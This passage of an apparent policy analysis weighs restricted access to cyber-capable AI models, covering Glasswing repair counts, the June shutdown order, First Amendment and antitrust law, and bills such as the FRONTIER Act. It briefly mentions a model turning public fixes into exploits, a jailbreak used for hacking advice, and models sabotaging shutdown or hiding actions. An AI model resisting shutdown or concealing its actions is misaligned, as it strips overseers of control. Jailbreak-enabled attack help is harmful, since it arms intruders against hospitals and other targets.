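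Researchers can disagree about whether a comparable model has already appeared. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview had "now arrived". On that view, Mythos Preview's protected period ended when GLM-5.3 was released in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Glasswing. But if Epoch AI measured its six-to-seven-month lag from that release, GLM-5.3 only matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. The two findings could both be right if GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks but worse across a wider range of security tasks.

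### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation treats access as either restricted or open. But a developer can release a model to the public and keep strong safeguards on it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. OpenAI also kept its standard safeguards on GPT-5.6 after the public launch. If those safeguards stop most attackers, people remain partly protected after public release, and the 13-day figure understates the benefit.

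Leaks and unauthorised use can end the protected period early, much as the 2023 leak of LLaMA quickly ended Meta's control of the model's weights. Hosted models are easier to control, though many people who break the rules still get access to Anthropic's public ones. The restricted models have far fewer users, whom Anthropic checks more closely, so unauthorised use is probably rarer. But each new partner adds employees and accounts that an attacker might exploit.

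The two times in the formula also affect each other. If rivals improve their models by copying the answers of public ones, a longer restriction could delay the comparable model. Epoch AI's estimate comes from a period when rivals could reach most closed models through ordinary or fraudulent accounts, so it may understate how long a strict restriction would remain effective.

Repairs can also expose users to attack. When an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw, often before users have received the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work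 overall. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. How much a head start helps therefore depends on how quickly repairs reach users, as well as how quickly maintainers write them.

### What defenders have repaired

The most detailed public evidence on the head start comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. The company lists its findings in a public ledger, which Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has been checking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives his breakdown of the 7,349 entries as of 2 November. Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed, had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, and had yet to report another 193. The rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

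In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted only 15 more fixes since 8 September, although Anthropic's models had produced almost 12,000 more findings. He called the results damning. However, Anthropic (2026) reports more fixes for the same date on a separate dashboard.

| As of 2 November 2026 | VulnCheck's count of the ledger | Anthropic's dashboard |
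|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, including those since fixed | 5,083 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 217 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The two counts are almost identical for flaws Anthropic reported but differ for flaws maintainers have fixed. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but it waits before revealing which project a flaw affects, so the ledger may still list some repaired flaws as only reported.

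The apparent trend also depends on the choice of count. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By November, the ledger's total had grown by 7% and the dashboard's by almost half. If the dashboard is right, repairs were slow but had not stalled.

Even by Anthropic's figures, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known repair by November, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than two months. Some of those reports were probably wrong, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate does not cover the unchecked reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in Garrity's analysis, 19 were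 not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. Yet DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that the project fixed in October.

Claude also tends to overrate the danger of flaws. Among those that both Claude and maintainers had rated as of September, Claude had classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reports fell between October and November because the company had found many duplicates.

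The main constraint is a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Keeping a model restricted for longer helps them only if they can work through the backlog in that time. More paid maintainers might therefore improve security more than a longer restriction would.

Companies that repair their own products seem to have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and does not show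 how many of the flaws they repaired.

Some repairs did not depend on a restricted model. Techzine reported that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which used the less capable Opus 4.7 and was available to Anthropic's enterprise customers. A fair test of the defenders' head start would count only the repairs they could not have made with such tools.

VulnCheck also tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had used their head start to repair the flaws before attackers could exploit them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the flaws with similar ones that nobody repaired early.

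### What restrictions cost defenders

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost access along with attackers. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the open letter against the government's order. The number of signers soon grew to 126 in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* and nearly 150 in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

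The signers wrote that programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws in new and decades-old code before adversaries find them. They considered it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason", according to AP's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). Stamos also told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", which he feared could discourage companies from building such tools.

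Two of the signers' arguments are in tension. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and named alternatives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. If attackers could easily switch to another model, many defenders could too, so the shutdown would have done little to protect people but would also have hindered defenders little.

Switching may be harder for defenders, though. A bank may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, while a criminal can use whatever works. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". The signers did not estimate how many flaws went unrepaired during the shutdown, so the extent of the harm is unknown. Some signers also sell security products and services, so they have a commercial interest in keeping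 access to good models.

The signers also thought China's government probably had more capable models than the published ones. If they were right, restricting an American model would give no protected period against Chinese state hackers, though it might still slow ordinary criminals.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The warning supports giving defenders a head start. But the expected targets included hospitals and water treatment plants, which makes it harder to justify limiting early access to a short list of partners.

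### Concentrated power and permanent release

A restriction can do harm even if it stops some attacks, because it gives a few companies and officials control over a technology that everyone else may need. John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE told The National that the United States was heading towards a future in which "the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. Leicht worries that start-ups that cannot experiment with the best models will discover fewer uses for them, and that countries with access could become much richer and safer than those without it.

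Defenders of restrictions reply that a developer can admit more users later if it has been too strict, but cannot undo an unrestricted release. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. AISI therefore describes the risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights as "persistent and irreversible".

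This reply is convincing for weights, but most of the recent disputes concern hosted models, which a company can withdraw. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user in the world in one evening. The permanence of a release is a good reason not to publish the weights of Mythos 5, but a much weaker reason to refuse a hospital's security tester an account that Anthropic could close the next day. Damage done before the account closes may still be permanent, especially in biology, so strict limits on access are easier to justify there.

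Concentrated power can also be difficult to reverse. A security company with six months of exclusive access may permanently win customers from its competitors, and officials used to approving a developer's partners may be reluctant to stop. The objection is weaker when a restriction is short and many kinds of organisation can qualify for access, and stronger when the gatekeeper can extend the restriction indefinitely and sells products to the organisations it selects.

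Open-weight models limit both the gatekeepers' power and the protection they can offer. If an American developer refuses the firm in Tirana, the firm can download GLM-5.3, keep the hospitals' data on its own server and use a model that no supplier can withdraw. An intruder who wants to attack the same hospitals can download it too. In that case, the firm goes without a better model and the developer loses a customer, but the intruder still has a capable tool.

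## Legal limits and proposed rules for gatekeepers

A refused applicant such as the firm in Tirana can find another model more easily than it can win in court. US law limits what officials may do to a developer, but it seldom requires a developer to serve a particular customer. Most reform proposals since June 2026 likewise set detailed rules for officials but give customers few rights.

### Powers that only Congress can grant

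A federal agency can restrict a model only if a statute allows it. The president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but an executive order alone cannot create new penalties or a licensing system, as the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), only Congress could set up and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

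When an agency uses a general statute for a purpose that Congress did not foresee, judges may apply the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. Deciding who may use the country's most capable AI models could well be such a matter. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a licensing system for models would need new legislation.

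Commerce could reply that Congress has clearly given it broad power over exports. That argument is strong if a company sends weights abroad, but weaker for a hosted model, because lawyers disagree about whether using one is an export. The Supreme Court has mostly applied the doctrine to domestic regulation, so judges might hesitate to use it against a national security order.

New legislation would not solve the problem of slow rulemaking. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect, which Mark and Scher warn may be too slow for AI. One bill now in Congress would give officials 180 days to write their first rules, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones in computer security.

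### Court review of export controls

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn most federal agency decisions if they are arbitrary or lack a reasonable explanation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from this kind of review and from the usual requirement to seek public comment. A developer that receives an is-informed letter therefore generally cannot ask a judge whether Commerce weighed the evidence sensibly.

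The developer can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted clearly outside its statutory powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, because an agency can misread a law without clearly exceeding its powers. Legion LegalTech made both arguments in its lawsuit over the June order.

One reason to limit review is that judges may know less than officials about foreign intelligence services. Another is that a public comment period would give a hostile buyer time to stock up on chips before a ban. These reasons are less persuasive when an order takes a service away from millions of ordinary users. Review was available in the supply-chain dispute, where Judge Lin could examine the defence department's reasons and reject them.

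### Prior restraint and the rules for licensing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

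The government had more success in 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the injunction. The newspaper's publication had also made the injunction pointless, much as a restriction on a model becomes pointless once attackers can download an equivalent.

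A requirement to get permission before speaking is also a prior restraint, but courts accept some licensing systems if they include safeguards. Mark and Scher draw four from Supreme Court cases about film censorship, protest marches and business permits:

- The standards must be clear enough to prevent officials from deciding however they like.
- Officials must decide promptly.
- An applicant must be able to challenge a refusal in court.
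- The government must justify the refusal, so the applicant does not have to prove that the speech is harmless.

A permit system needs fewer safeguards if it regulates only when, where or how people speak, regardless of what they say. For instance, a city can require a permit for any large event in a park, as long as the permit standards limit officials' discretion.

Courts also examine a law more closely if it regulates speech based on its content. A law that singles out a subject must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, while a content-neutral law needs only a substantial relation to an important interest. A rule requiring every developer to protect its servers from thieves would be content-neutral. A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen would probably face strict scrutiny because it depends on what the model writes.

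Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States. This helps a government that wants to act on a risk before anyone has been hurt. However, the government in *Holder* had evidence of the organisations' past violence, and a government may have much less evidence about a new model.

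If using Fable 5 counted as protected expression, the June order would have been hard to defend, because Commerce had published no standard, judges had limited power of review, and Anthropic had to persuade officials to grant a licence. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information, even from foreign propagandists. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965 when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist literature from abroad.

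Informal requests are harder to challenge because they leave no licensing decision to review. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. To rely on that ruling, a company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have to show that its use of the model was protected expression and that officials had coerced OpenAI. The best evidence might be in the messages about trusted partners that the government has refused to release.

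### From encryption code to model weights

US export rules once classed strong encryption software as a weapon. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle, an encryption method he had developed, along with its source code. Officials told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that he could not teach his own work or discuss it at conferences without risking punishment.

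A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel found that the government's encryption licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but it did not extend its reasoning to object code, the form that a computer runs. The ruling never became binding precedent, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rules.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said judges should also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code can be expressive but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Under these cases, a developer has a reasonable chance of showing that its code is speech, but the government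 could well succeed in restricting it anyway.

This law is hard to apply to model weights. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights. A person cannot read a trillion numbers and learn an idea from them. The weights are instructions for a machine, so they resemble object code more than the source code in Bernstein.

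That argument is about weights as a message, but weights are also a means of producing messages. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, though neither is speech. If a model's output is protected, a restriction on its weights could be unconstitutional for a similar reason. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may output.

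The answer may also depend on how a developer releases its model. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to study has a claim somewhat like Bernstein's. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, so it would have to rely more on the model's answers and on its customers' right to receive them. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either claim.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though courts have not settled whether weights are speech. If courts later decide that weights are not speech, the government will have lost little by publishing its standards and making decisions quickly. If they decide that weights are speech, a court could strike down a system without those protections in the first lawsuit against it.

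### A company's freedom to refuse

The First Amendment restrains the government and does not require a private developer to sell to anyone. A customer can enforce its contract, but developers' standard terms allow them to suspend accounts on broad grounds and rule out most of the compensation a customer might seek.

Competition law also starts from a company's freedom to choose its customers. In the United States, a single company's refusal to deal is usually illegal only if the company has or is close to having monopoly power and uses the refusal to protect it. In the best-known example, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales for no good business reason.

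In *Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court described its earlier *Aspen Skiing* decision as close to the limit of antitrust liability. It warned that forcing companies to share may discourage them from investing, and that judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms.

Windsurf's loss of Claude capacity in 2025 looks a little like *Aspen Skiing*, because Anthropic turned away a company that a rival planned to buy and that wanted to keep paying. But Windsurf would have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, or was close to it, even though OpenAI and Google were selling competing models. Anthropic also said it was short of computing power, which is a plausible business reason for the cutoff. An agreement among several developers to refuse the same customer would be legally riskier, because the law is stricter about joint boycotts than about one company's refusal to sell.

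European law gives customers slightly more help. A dominant company normally has to supply a rival only if its product is indispensable. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, however, the EU's highest court relaxed that condition for platforms built for other companies to use. A developer's API is arguably such a platform. The customer would still have to prove that the developer was dominant, and the developer could still argue that safety justified its refusal.

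### Duties to serve

A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, must serve the public on reasonable terms without unjustified discrimination. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed non-discrimination rules for parts of the AI industry. Such a rule could require a frontier model developer to offer similar terms to similar customers, and stop it from favouring its own coding tool over a customer's.

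The case for a duty is that there are few suppliers and they have conflicts of interest. An ordinary shop that turns someone away does little harm, because the customer can usually buy the same thing elsewhere.

But a provider must be able to refuse dangerous customers. Traditional carriers could refuse explosives or a violent passenger, so a duty to serve can include exceptions. However, a developer often has only weak evidence of what an applicant intends. In the earlier invented example, fewer than 2% of the applicants who failed an identity check were malicious. If the law required the developer to show that an applicant was probably dangerous before refusing them, the developer would have to admit everyone who failed the check, including the malicious applicants. Attackers could also sue to find out how the developer detects them.

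A duty to serve is therefore easier to justify for a public model with strong safeguards than for Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber. For restricted models, a law could require a fair procedure and leave the final decision to the developer. It could make developers publish their criteria, disclose any reason for a refusal that would not help an attacker, and have a second person review the refusal. The Tirana firm might still be refused, but it would know whether to replace an expired document or look for another supplier.

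Congress could also require developers to give a defined group access. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make large frontier developers give certain maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Officials can identify these maintainers by their software, so developers would have to guess less about motives. The Tirana firm would not qualify because it tests hospitals' networks and does not maintain shared software.

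### Proposals for limiting officials' power

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a released model, that Congress define each agency's role by statute, and that emergency orders require written evidence and an expiry date. De Mooy instead asks which models any review system covers, how long it can last, who gets access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn.

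Both want developers to be able to predict whether officials will examine their models. De Mooy points out that export rules on encryption long used public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified.

Training computation offers a simpler threshold because a developer can measure it in advance. De Mooy accepts it only as a first screen, since better methods and later training can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and partly addresses this problem by also counting later training. But it would let officials only raise the threshold, not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models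 with less computation, covering those models would require a new law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices and which earn at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It would not cover a dangerous model from a start-up with few customers.

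The proposals also differ over who should decide. The Atlantic Council would let BIS restrict a model only after CAISI, the government's testing centre, had made a written finding against it. This would separate measuring the danger from issuing the order, though the think tank concedes that CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official.

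Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. These checks would apply regardless of which legal authority officials used and would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

| Proposal | Who could restrict a model | Main condition | Time limit | Challenge |
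|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | BIS, after a CAISI finding | Broad, ongoing harm | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Published appeal process |
| De Mooy | Reviewers, or officials with another legal power | Published standards | A fixed maximum, then release | Another government authority |
| Center for American Progress | Executive branch | Left to Congress | Temporary | Courts, possibly Congress |
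| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Hearing, then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Loss of control or serious unintended harm | None reported; measures must be proportionate | Request within 48 hours, then an appeals court |

The Brennan Center asked what happens under the executive order if the 30-day review ends while the government and the developer still disagree. Under De Mooy's proposal, the developer could release the model by default. An understaffed agency could therefore miss the deadline and let a dangerous model go on sale. De Mooy would let officials prevent that by invoking a defined legal power and stating their reasons.

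The Atlantic Council's condition of "broad, ongoing harm" seems too strict because, read literally, it would make officials wait for an attack to begin. The FRONTIER Act would let them act sooner, when a risk is present or impending.

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns models that act against their developers' wishes, for example by sabotaging a shutdown command or hiding their actions. Officials could also intervene if a model's unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They would have to consider milder measures, such as disabling one ability, and whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill probably would not have covered the June order, because a person who uses a jailbreak to get hacking advice is misusing a model that its developer still controls.

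Two broader plans deal less directly with access. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would establish CAISI in law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and require independent audits of large developers. It would also order a study of how officials pressure AI companies to limit expression. Its official summary includes no power to shut down a model. Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training in the November essay that announced Anthropic's release pause. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would restrict a developer's own work before any customer was involved.

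None of the three bills is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, and they had not formally introduced it when the law firm DLA Piper wrote *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, they turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act and introduced that bill on 23 July. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

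Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what the next Congress will do about AI.

### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed procedure for an emergency order. If it had been law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, the case could have gone as follows.

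| Stage | What happened | What section 8 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Calls on the day, with conflicting accounts of the warning | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or a written explanation of why there was no time |
| In the order | A licence requirement and a general reference to foreign intelligence | The preliminary basis, the conduct causing the risk, conditions for lifting the order and any possible fix |
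| Congress | Members asked for the evidence on 18 June | A copy of the order and its basis by 15 June |
| Hearing | Private negotiation | Application by 22 June and a decision within 30 days, with Commerce bearing the burden of proof |
| Expiry | No date | 27 July at the latest, unless Commerce issued a final order |
| Lifting the order | Private letters on 26 and 30 June | A published written decision, with sensitive details removed |

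The models might have been offline for just as long. Commerce could have issued a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and the actual restrictions ended after 18 days. Anthropic could have asked Commerce to lift the order, but officials would have had 14 days to answer. The main benefit would have been that Anthropic knew from the first evening what officials wanted fixed, if a fix was possible, and could have started work on the right filter.

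Commerce could also have written a narrower order. Section 8 allows restrictions on particular uses, groups or channels, or on a model that lacks a specified safeguard. Lutnick could have barred Fable 5 until Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique, without mentioning nationality.

Officials might not have met the bill's test. They would have needed to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in damage. Helping someone build a cyber weapon counts only if the help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that other public models gave the same help. Commerce could have replied that help from rival models should not count as publicly available, citing another clause that excludes information people can already get from "a source other than a foundation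 model".

Except on certain constitutional claims, judges could not have reviewed a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. Officials could therefore have kept a model offline for weeks and then let the order lapse, without ever having to defend their evidence in court. If judges decided that a model's output is speech, this delay could leave the procedure open to challenge as a prior restraint.

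The bill has a larger gap because it would make section 8 the only way for officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but would not limit restrictions made for other reasons. Commerce could again use export controls by citing foreign military intelligence services, as Lutnick did in June. Anthropic would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk. Congress could close the gap by applying section 8 to any order that withdraws a released model, whatever reason officials give.

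Customers would gain little, because only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. Commerce would have to publish a final order but not a provisional one, so a hospital, or the firm in Tirana that tests its network, could lose a model for 45 days without seeing the government's reasons.
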